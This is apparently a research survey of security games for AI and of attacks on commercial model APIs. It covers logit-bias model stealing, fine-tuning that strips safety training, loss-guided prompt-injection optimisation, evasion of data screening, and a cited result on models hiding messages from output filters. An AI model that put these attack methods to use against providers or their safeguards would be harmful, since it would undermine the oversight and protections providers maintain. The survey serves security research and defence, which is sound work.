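In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) extend the method from training data to almost any misbehaviour by an AI system. They divide the system into a learning phase and an inference phase. The learning phase can have several rounds, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. The inference phase takes a prompt and a context and returns a result. The context is whatever the application adds to the prompt, such as system instructions, retrieved documents or tool outputs. They call the whole system an "AIOracle", although the attacker in the game may not be able to query it.

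Four flags describe what the attacker can do. The first two apply to particular training rounds.

| Flag | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| see_model | See the model as it stands after a given round |
| inject_learn | Replace the training data for a given round |
| inject_infer | Choose the context that goes with the final prompt |
| black_box | Query the finished model before choosing the final prompt |

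The game also needs two yes-or-no tests. The first, φ, is true if a result is acceptable (correct, useful and harmless) for its prompt and context. The second, ψ, is true if the attacker's win was trivial. The game runs as follows.

1. The challenger starts with an empty model and an empty record of the attacker's notes.
2. At the start of each training round, the challenger collects a set of training data.
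3. If the attacker has see_model for the previous round, they receive the current model. Otherwise they receive nothing.
4. The attacker proposes replacement data and updates their notes. If they lack inject_learn for this round, the challenger ignores the proposal and keeps the original data.
5. The challenger trains the model on whichever data remains, and begins the next round.
6. After the last round, an attacker with see_model for that round receives the finished model, and an attacker with black_box gets an oracle that runs it on any prompt and context.
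7. The attacker chooses a final prompt and context. If they lack inject_infer, the challenger blanks the context.
8. The challenger runs the model. If the result passes φ, the attacker loses.
9. If ψ is true, the attacker also loses. Otherwise they win.

White-box access in this game means having the see_model flag for the last round, which supplies only the model. Villa and colleagues define white-box access more broadly in their prose, where the attacker also knows the training data.

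The attacker's advantage is Pr[win] − (1 − p), where p is the system's completeness, the probability of an acceptable result when nobody is attacking. If p is 0.97 and an attacker wins 40% of the time, the advantage is 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37. However, p has to hold for any efficient procedure that chooses the prompt and context without access to the model, including one that copies a published jailbreak prompt. If that prompt works half the time, p can be at most 0.5, so the attack lowers the system's completeness and adds nothing to the attacker's advantage. A developer who reported a small advantage without p could therefore be describing a very unsafe model.

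### The fine-tuning customer in four flags

The flags describe a customer with a fine-tuning endpoint fairly well. The customer has black_box and inject_infer, plus inject_learn for the last round, but not see_model. If the provider screens uploaded data, the screening can be part of the learning algorithm for that round.

The outsider with the leaked architecture has no flags, and the leak gives them no added advantage in the game, because a security definition that covers every efficient attacker already includes those with the architecture written into their programs. These programs cannot also contain the weights, because the challenger trains a new model each time the game runs. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the architecture public and the weights in the role of the secret key.

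The game allows queries to the black_box oracle only after the last training round, but a real customer can query the original model, choose training examples based on its answers, test the retrained model and then train again. Phan and Pointcheval's result for encryption is a reason not to assume that queries after training can replace queries made before or between training rounds.

People who download a model fit this game less well than the customer does. They have see_model, so they can retrain their own copy. But step 8 tests only the challenger's model, so outputs from that copy cannot win the game.

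#### When an attacker trained the model

The rule against trivial wins exists for attackers who control training data. Villa and colleagues give the example of an attacker who trains a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asks it whether elephants can fly. The model's answer is wrong, but it only repeats what the attacker taught it. If the attacker never has inject_learn, ψ is always false. Otherwise, ψ should depend on how the attacker changed the data and on the final prompt, context and result, but Villa and colleagues do not say how to compute it.

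For a fine-tuning customer, almost everything depends on ψ. Suppose the customer uploads a document of dangerous instructions and the retrained model reproduces it. This looks trivial, because the customer already had the document. Now suppose the uploads contain no such instructions, but the retrained model outputs dangerous details that it learned in pre-training and used to withhold. The customer has obtained something new, and the provider's safeguards have failed. Many cases would fall between these two, such as when the uploads contain part of the answer and the model completes it.

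Encryption also has a rule against trivial wins, which forbids the CCA2 attacker from submitting the challenge ciphertext itself for decryption. A computer can enforce this by comparing two strings. The rule is deliberately narrow. The ciphertext (8, 4) is related to (8, 2), and a rule that banned related ciphertexts would have blocked the attack on ElGamal and made a weak scheme look secure. A broad ψ carries the same risk. If any output that resembled the training data counted as trivial, a provider could dismiss real failures of its safeguards as the customer's own doing.

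An evaluator could adapt the baseline from the privacy games by giving the same uploads and computing budget to someone who has only a freely downloadable model, and measuring how often that person obtains an equally harmful result. That rate would be G, and only success above it would count against the closed model. The recited document would rightly not count, since any model can learn to repeat a text. The score would also depend on the best downloadable model available, so the same endpoint would look safer each time a stronger one appeared. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the harm the endpoint adds, but less useful for judging whether the provider's safeguards work.

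### Oracles for gray-box access

Villa and colleagues state that their games do not model gray-box attackers. The game has see_model for access to the complete model and black_box for ordinary queries, but no option for access between the two. Yet their table of attacks lists gray-box as one of the settings for prompt injection, which inserts an attacker's instructions into the model's input, and for jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training.

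More flags could fill the gap, but oracles would do it better, because an oracle specifies what goes in and what comes out. A closed model might need these:

| Oracle | The attacker submits | The attacker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A prompt, opening words for the reply and a temperature | Text |
| Score | A prompt and biases for chosen tokens | Log-probabilities for some tokens |
| Embed | A text | One vector |
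| Tune | Training examples, permitted settings and the name of a starting model | The name of a new model |
| Read | A prompt and a layer | Activations at that layer |
| Steer | A prompt, a layer and a vector to add there | Text from the altered run |

An attacker profile lists prior knowledge, oracles and a budget for each oracle. The outsider knows the leaked architecture and has no oracles. The customer might know the public documentation and have 100,000 calls to Sample and five to Tune. The query counter that Salem and colleagues describe would enforce those limits. A provider that withdrew log-probabilities would remove Score from the profile and leave the rest unchanged.

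Tune has no counterpart in the encryption game. A decryption oracle computes the same function on every call, while each call to Tune creates a new model that the attacker can pass to the other oracles. The game would have to allow calls in any order, which would also solve the timing problem, and specify which of the resulting models the final test covers.

### Where the analogy weakens

In the encryption game, the challenger decides who won by comparing two bits. The AI game needs φ, which Villa and colleagues say cannot be implemented. No program can decide in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless, and the standard varies with the application and with who sets it. Experimenters therefore have to use a substitute. Villa and colleagues note that tests of prompt injection often just search the output for a keyword. Such a test may count failed attacks as successes and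 miss harm that doesn't involve the keyword. The game still defines what experimenters should estimate, but the accuracy of their estimate depends on how well the substitute matches φ.

Villa and colleagues suggest using one system to propose a result and a second, the filter, to accept or reject it. They sketch a proof that the combination is secure if both parts are. If the parts have completeness p₁ and p₂, the pair has completeness of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, so two parts that each work 95% of the time give a system that works at least 90% of the time. The theorem helps with design because engineers can study the parts separately, but it does not show that a secure filter exists. If the filter is a language model, its builders still have the original problem of proving that a language model is secure.

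A 2025 paper by Ball, Gluch and colleagues gives a reason for doubt by proving, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient output filter can work for some models. As Villa and colleagues explain it, the proof constructs a malicious model that hides messages in harmless-looking text, which the test for harm can detect but the filter cannot. Villa and colleagues object that such a model would violate their completeness requirement. The objection is correct, but it limits the result only for developers who can establish that their model meets the requirement, and developers cannot compute φ to check this.

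The other weakness is the shortage of proofs. Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by showing that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long believed to be hard. Nobody has a comparable problem on which to base proofs about harmful output. Even for the narrower privacy games, Salem and colleagues write that "Proofs of resilience are rare in the literature".

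Their main exception is differential privacy, a way of training that adds enough randomness to limit the influence of any one record. A parameter ε sets the limit, and a second parameter δ, normally tiny, allows for rare failures. In a game where the attacker chooses the whole training set except for one record, and then guesses which of two candidates filled the gap, the best possible advantage is

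Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ close to zero, this bound is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 0.999, which guarantees almost nothing. The bounds hold against every attacker in the game, including one with the weights, but none is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Villa and colleagues argue that a useful model could not meet the cryptographic standard in this game anyway. Imagine a classifier that learns to label pictures of cats and dogs from n examples. Swap the labels on the training examples one at a time. By the end, the classifier should call cats dogs, so its answers have to change somewhere along the way. If no single swap makes a noticeable difference, n swaps cannot add up to a complete reversal unless n is very large. The resulting bound is

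accuracy ≤ 1/2 + nε

where ε now stands for how far above 1/2 the best attacker's chance of guessing correctly can rise. If ε is negligible and n is not astronomically large, the classifier does little better than a coin.

From this they conclude that existing approaches to confidentiality fundamentally conflict with usefulness, but the bound supports only a weaker claim. The proof rules out negligible leakage for a model that learns its labels from the data, but not leakage small enough for the confidentiality guarantee to be worthwhile. With a million training examples and an ε of 0.01, the upper bound on accuracy is 10,000.5, which is no limit because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Even an ε of one in a million leaves room for perfect accuracy.

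The difference between small and negligible matters most when attackers can try again. If the chance of success is negligible, no realistic number of attempts makes it significant. If an attack on a language model works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 459 attempts have a 99% chance. Villa and colleagues estimate that almost certain success takes 1/p prompts, where p is the chance of success per attempt. In this example that is 100 prompts, which is too low by a factor of more than four if almost certain means 99%. An encryption scheme can be secure against every attacker who makes a polynomial number of calls, but a security claim about a language model has to include the number of calls.

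## Log-probabilities combined with logit bias

In early 2024, two research groups showed that customers of OpenAI's API could combine two harmless-looking features, logit bias and the returned log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, to learn secrets about its closed models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the width of five models and extracted the last layer of two of them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. OpenAI and Google then restricted the combination, so the original attack no longer works.

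Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters. K₀ contains little more than the general design that most language models share, while K₁ contains numbers from inside the model.

### Why outputs reveal a model's width

Call the matrix in a model's last layer W, and the hidden vector that it multiplies g. The logits are then:

z = W g

W has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the h entries in the hidden vector. The model's width, h, is usually much smaller than l. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

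Every output therefore has l entries but depends on only h numbers. Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce these results:

| Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7, −1) |

The third row of logits is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would also produce a row that is a linear combination of those two, so the outputs have rank 2, meaning only two of the rows are independent. Someone who saw only the right-hand column could work out that the model has width 2.

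For a real model, let the columns of a matrix Q be the logits from n prompts, and let the columns of H be the corresponding hidden vectors. Then Q = W H, so the rank of Q is at most h. It equals h if W and H both have rank h, which normally requires only that the attacker send at least h varied prompts.

Rounding errors make each real output slightly independent of the others, so an exact count would fail. Carlini and colleagues instead use singular value decomposition, which splits Q into separate directions and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply where the real directions end and only rounding error remains. On five of six open models, this gave the true width to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because eleven of the model's directions are so faint that they disappear at its normal precision. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model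 effectively uses, which can be fewer than its full width.

### Correcting for log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned logits, but several returned log-probabilities. A log-probability is a logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), a term that changes from prompt to prompt. In the toy model, this term is about 3.49 for the first prompt, 4.35 for the second and 7.07 for the third. Since 3.49 and 4.35 don't add up to 7.07, the third set of log-probabilities is not the sum of the first two, as it was for the logits. Each entry differs from that sum by about 0.78. This raises the rank to 3, so taking the rank as the model's width overstates the width by one.

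Subtracting each output's own mean from all its entries removes the unwanted term. The toy outputs become:

(0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75)

(−0.5, 1.5, 2.5, −3.5)

(−0.25, 0.75, 3.75, −4.25)

The third is again the sum of the first two. Finlayson and colleagues apply this correction before they count. Measuring every token against one fixed reference token works equally well.

### Why the attacker cannot recover W exactly

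The same decomposition also gives the attacker a version of W, but not W itself. The attacker sees only the product W H, and for any invertible h × h matrix G,

W H = (W G)(G⁻¹ H)

If we double the first column of W in the toy model and halve the first entry of every hidden vector, the logits don't change. For example, the first row of W becomes (2, 0) and the first hidden vector becomes (1, 1), but the first logit is still 2. An attacker therefore couldn't tell the two models apart with any number of queries. Carlini and colleagues prove that this problem affects real transformers, the standard design for language models, because the earlier layers can change to produce the altered hidden vectors. Their attack recovers W G, where G is an unknown matrix.

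Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which in principle narrows the possibilities for G. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid. Its shape rules out stretches such as the doubling above and leaves only rotations and reflections. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to exploit this, but *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that fits the ellipsoid to log-probabilities. An attacker cannot determine the remaining rotation from outputs alone, but one who could also read the activations could solve for W exactly.

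The correction for log-probabilities also prevents an attacker from recovering part of W. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits for a given prompt by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### How logit bias widened the view

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. These five tokens varied with the prompt, so a caller could not compare outputs token by token across prompts.

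Logit bias removed this limit. A caller could add a large bias B to any token, which pushed it into the top five, and the API then reported its log-probability. Let R be the likeliest token without any bias, and let y stand for the returned log-probabilities. Then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The unknown term in the log-probabilities is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the toy model's first output, token 3 is the most likely, with a logit of 3, and token 2 has a logit of 1. Adding a bias of 10 to token 2 makes its log-probability 8 higher than token 3's. Subtracting the bias gives −2, the true difference between their logits.

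R takes one of the five places, so each query covers four other tokens, and 25,000 queries cover the whole vocabulary for one prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needs only slightly more than h tokens for each. Logit bias, a write affordance that developers used to steer text, had let attackers see values for every token instead of only five.

Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for APIs that return less information. They measured, in bits of precision, how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones.

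| What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability of the top token only | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| The chosen token, with no log-probabilities | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In the last case, the attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely, which equals the gap between its logit and the highest logit. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already used this approach to recover full sets of probabilities. Log-probabilities therefore let the attacker use far fewer queries, but the attack is possible with logit bias alone.

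### Costs and sizes

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

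OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data. With the best-matching G, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001. In their tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02.

These attacks were cheap but needed up to 20 million queries for ada's last layer and 40 million for babbage's. Most of the systems surveyed by Grosse and colleagues would have cut the attacker off long before that.

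Finlayson and colleagues did publish a width for gpt-3.5-turbo, using a slightly later version of the model. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and estimated that the attack cost under $1,000. The sharp drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, which they treat as an upper limit. They estimate the true width at 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the count up. But babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two, and three times that width, 4,608, would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs. So 4,096 is an educated guess, as is their inference that the model had around 7 billion active parameters.

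### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini's team describes the disclosure in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper. They had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

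OpenAI kept both features but stopped logit bias from changing the returned log-probabilities. A user reported this in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, adding that a bias still affected which token the model chose. The user had relied on the old behaviour to see log-probabilities for a chosen set of tokens. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noted that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of five. A caller could therefore see log-probabilities for more tokens per query but could no longer choose which tokens.

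A threat model that lists an attacker's affordances one at a time would miss this change. It would have listed log-probabilities and logit bias both before and after March 2024, although the main attack worked only before. An attacker profile built from oracles can record that the Score oracle's log-probabilities reflected the caller's biases before the change but not afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues considered several other defences. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but also stop developers from using it to control a model's output. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of that control. A provider could also add false dimensions to make the model look wider, or add noise to the logits. Noise may not hide the width well. In Khilar's toy model, the attack still found the right width when the noise was as large as the logits, although the recovered weights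 became less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the logits that specifically target the rank estimate and are meant to preserve text quality.

The fix that OpenAI and Google chose makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack was about ten times cheaper when it could use both features together. At ten times the price, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000, which a rival company could easily afford. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker has to do most of the work only once. After mapping the space of possible outputs, the attacker can reconstruct further outputs from far fewer queries, and can also share the map, so that part of one attacker's K₁ becomes part of another's K₀.

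### What each feature reveals by itself

Later papers found leaks that need only one of the two features. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, uses a single API call and no bias to infer the number format in which a model computes its logits. All 20 log-probabilities differ from the logits by the same constant, so the researchers search for a constant that turns them back into numbers a given format can store. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed logits in a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

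Log-probabilities can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, with better-than-chance accuracy, details of an input that the user had not asked about.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use logit bias without log-probabilities. In exact arithmetic, raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing that a caller can see. But computers round, and the spacing between the numbers they can store doubles at each power of two. Two logits just below 32 may therefore round differently from two just above it, even if the difference within each pair is the same. A well-chosen bias can change which token ranks highest, and this reveals the absolute level of the logits, which log-probabilities don't reveal.

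An attacker who knows how the system does its arithmetic and roughly how large the logits are can recover a pair of logits exactly with 52 queries. Chen and Gong recovered logits for all 128 test inputs on each of three widely used programs for running models, using about 118 calls per input on average. They also extracted the whole last layer of a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to an unknown G. This included the part of W that the correction for log-probabilities hides. Even for a model this small, each extraction took at least 1.37 million token choices. They did not test any commercial API. They propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. In their tests, this closed the leak and did not change the chosen token for any of 9,216 random biases.

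### What the interfaces allow in late 2026

OpenAI still documents logit bias and up to 20 log-probabilities per token in its API reference, but not every model supports them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which work through a problem before they answer. The message gives no reason, so the restriction may have nothing to do with model stealing. According to OpenAI, users cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so if the same restriction applies, they cannot get log-probabilities from it at all. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest reported that it accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities.

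Other providers vary in whether they return log-probabilities and how many. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five per token, xAI returned eight, and the rest returned 20.

Access can differ between two routes to the same model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues did obtain log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0.

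### How much one layer is worth

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, W has about 262 million entries (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. The earlier layers compute the hidden vectors, so an attacker with only W could not generate text. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They leave open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does, in which a rival trains a new model to imitate the original's answers.

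They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The method depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the layers below it include nonlinear operations. Khilar argues that a better algorithm would not solve this, because different lower layers can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower matrix could change without affecting any output. However, that number comes from the toy's design. Its inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, and those weights would have affected the outputs if the inputs had used all 64. Khilar's other examples, such as adding two neurons that cancel each other out, do not depend on unused dimensions, but they don't show how much of a real model an attacker would be unable to recover.

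The result matters more for showing that the black-box label can be misleading. Callers with ordinary paid access and no inside knowledge obtained weights from a commercial model for a few dollars, using a kind of attack that most researchers had dismissed as impractical.

Finlayson and colleagues think the leak does more good than harm, because customers can use it to check up on providers. The set of outputs that a model can produce works as a signature. If the outputs change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. Customers could also use the signature to catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own, although slight retraining might be enough to avoid detection. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that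 providers didn't need to change their APIs. When OpenAI and Google made full outputs more expensive to collect, they also made these checks more expensive for their customers.

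## Fine-tuning endpoints

OpenAI and Google blocked the cheapest attack on their models' last layers by changing how two features worked together, and customers kept both features. Fine-tuning is harder to fix this way, because customers pay to change the model's weights. They never see those weights and need to know almost nothing about the model before they start.

### How a hosted job runs

OpenAI divides the customer's work into building a dataset, uploading it, creating a training job and evaluating the result. Counting the provider's own checks, the process has five stages.

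1. **Upload.** The customer sends a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the reply the model should give. A few dozen examples can be enough for good results, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).
2. **Screening.** The provider checks the file for harmful content. Microsoft fails the job if it finds such content above a set severity, and tells the customer which categories of harm were responsible.
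3. **Training.** The provider's computers adjust the weights. The customer may choose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).
4. **Evaluation.** The provider tests the new model for harmful answers. Microsoft does this before the customer can deploy it.
5. **Use.** The customer receives the name of the new model and sends it prompts through the ordinary API, where the provider can continue to monitor them.

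Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how improbable the uploaded replies are under the model. For prompts xᵢ, replies yᵢ and weights Θ, the loss is

L(Θ) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; Θ)

A reply with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. The formula has no term for safety. If the training file contains no examples of the model declining harmful requests, nothing in the training preserves that behaviour, and it can fade even when the customer means no harm.

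Providers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

Another method, reinforcement fine-tuning, uses a grader supplied by the customer instead of example answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A custom grader is similar to a custom loss function, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts as white-box, but the customer still cannot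 see the model's weights.

### What small datasets did to GPT-4

Pelrine and colleagues tested fine-tuning on GPT-4 in 2023, when the feature was new. They sent each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests from a public collection and had an unmodified GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the shares of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
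|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% | 63.7% |
| Questions with harmful answers | 10 | Rejected by the filter | 89.6% |
| Questions with harmful answers | 100 | Rejected by the filter | 91.9% |
| Questions with safe answers | 100 | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary instructions with answers | 1,000 | 1.3% | 87.1% |
| Passages from books | 10,000 | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| The instructions and the book passages | 11,000 | 80.8% | 90.0% |

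OpenAI's filter rejected the openly harmful files for GPT-4 but accepted all the harmless ones, including 100 safe question-and-answer pairs that raised the share of harmful responses from 0.8% to 71.2%. However, fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions left GPT-4 almost unchanged.

These percentages come from test prompts with extra wording that encouraged the model to comply. The original GPT-4 consistently refused even these prompts. Without the extra wording, the model in the last row gave the most harmful kind of answer only 3.5% of the time. Fine-tuning had therefore made GPT-4 much more likely to comply when the prompt encouraged it to, but most harmful requests without that encouragement still failed.

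Pelrine and colleagues also state that as few as 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards, but their experiment did not test whether 15 examples make a model comply with dangerous requests. They mixed 15 hostile examples about one public figure into 2,269 harmless ones, then asked the retrained model 20 questions about that person. Negative answers rose from one to six. With 30 hostile examples, all 20 answers were negative. The experiment shows that hostile examples can bias a model against a chosen target even when they make up less than 1% of the dataset.

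If a company fine-tunes a model on its users' conversations, a few of those users might plant a bias that the model learns. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of fine-tuning security lists four kinds of access: tampering with someone else's training data, reading and editing weights directly, publishing a corrupted add-on for others to install, and using a hosted endpoint. Users who plant conversations have the first kind and may have no account with the model's provider.

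Fine-tuning can also make a model disclose information it would normally withhold. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on a small set of questions about email addresses, then asked it for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who were not in the fine-tuning data. Ten answers were correct. Eight of those were easy to guess from the person's name, so only two are good evidence that the model revealed something from its original training.

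A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples compromised its safeguards for less than $0.20. It concludes that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. However, GPT-3.5's safeguards were already weak. In Pelrine and colleagues' test, it gave the most harmful kind of answer 63.7% of the time before any fine-tuning.

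### Newer models

OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, but newer models have shown the same weakness. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune at the time. Training on as few as ten harmful examples eliminated almost all refusals, and the fine-tuned models gave specific, high-quality answers to nearly any harmful request.

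Such results are hard to compare because researchers use different training data, settings and measures. To provide a common test, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng et al., 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It tried 40 combinations of training settings for each pair of model and attack. It scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

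An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by no more than 10%. Heavy retraining can produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful help, and measuring only refusals would make that model appear dangerous.

Under this rule, each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist such attacks or to keep harmful behaviour from emerging. The attack from *Jailbreak-Tuning* was usually the most severe.

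These scores apply to an attacker who holds the weights. A customer of a hosted service has to get past the provider's screening and may not be able to try 40 combinations of settings. The scores are still relevant to closed models because they measure how much protection remains if the provider's other checks fail, and they suggest that a model's own safety training would not be enough.

The results also depended on the model. Further training after pre-training appeared to have opposite effects on Llama 3 and Qwen3, making one more resistant and the other less so. Li and colleagues found similar variation. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on modern ones, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. But harmless training examples could still weaken the safety training of newer models, as they had with GPT-4.

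### The training loss as a source of information

A fine-tuning endpoint also reports the loss as the job runs, so that customers can tell whether training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the reported loss to attack Google's Gemini models without using the retrained versions.

The loss on a single example contains much the same information as log-probabilities, which several providers have restricted. An attacker who wants a model to produce a certain reply can use the loss to tell which of two prompts makes that reply more likely. If the weights have barely changed when the service calculates the loss, the result describes the original model, which other customers use.

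Labunets and colleagues used the loss to guide an optimiser, a program that repeatedly adjusts a text to improve its score. They wanted to strengthen prompt injections hidden in documents or web pages that a model reads for a user. They tested the method on 40 injections from a public benchmark. As a control, they ran the optimiser with random numbers instead of the losses.

| Model | Original injections | Optimised with random numbers | Optimised with the training loss |
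|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control matters because the program tried many variations and kept the best, which raises the success rate even when its choices are random. Using the loss added about 21 percentage points for each model, the difference between the last two columns, which is a little over half of the total improvement. Injections developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash also worked more than 80% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but so did the random ones, so that result is little evidence of the loss's value.

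Each of Labunets and colleagues' injections took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which ran for about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, and the other queries for all the attacks cost less than $10 in total. The researchers say their jobs looked the same as ordinary ones to the provider, so screening would have been little help.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google ruled out very small learning rates and required at least four examples per batch, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. This resembles the earlier fix for logit bias, in that Google kept the endpoint and the loss but removed the settings that made the loss so informative. Honest customers also lost some control over training, as Labunets and colleagues had warned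 would happen with any such restriction.

An attacker profile should say what the Tune oracle returns. If Tune returns only the name of a new model, a provider that withdraws log-probabilities removes most of the information Score revealed. If Tune also returns a loss for individual examples, the attacker can still get some of that information. Labunets and colleagues call their access gray-box because it includes this loss.

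### Screening the data

OpenAI rejects a training file if too many of its examples break the company's usage policies. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) calls this pointwise detection because the filter judges one example at a time. Attackers can disguise the purpose of a training file so that this kind of filter flags none of its examples.

Davies and colleagues argue that better filters cannot solve the problem. If each example in a malicious file could just as well have come from an honest customer, a filter that rejects those examples will also reject the honest customer's file, and a filter that accepts them will let the attack through. The harm lies in a pattern across the examples, which the filter misses because it checks each one separately.

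They tested the argument on OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Their retrained models answered harmful multiple-choice questions and got past both OpenAI's safeguards and a stricter monitor that the researchers had built, which caught earlier attacks. The models only chose among four options, so each answer conveyed at most two bits of information, which is enough to show that the filter failed but far less than a page of instructions would convey.

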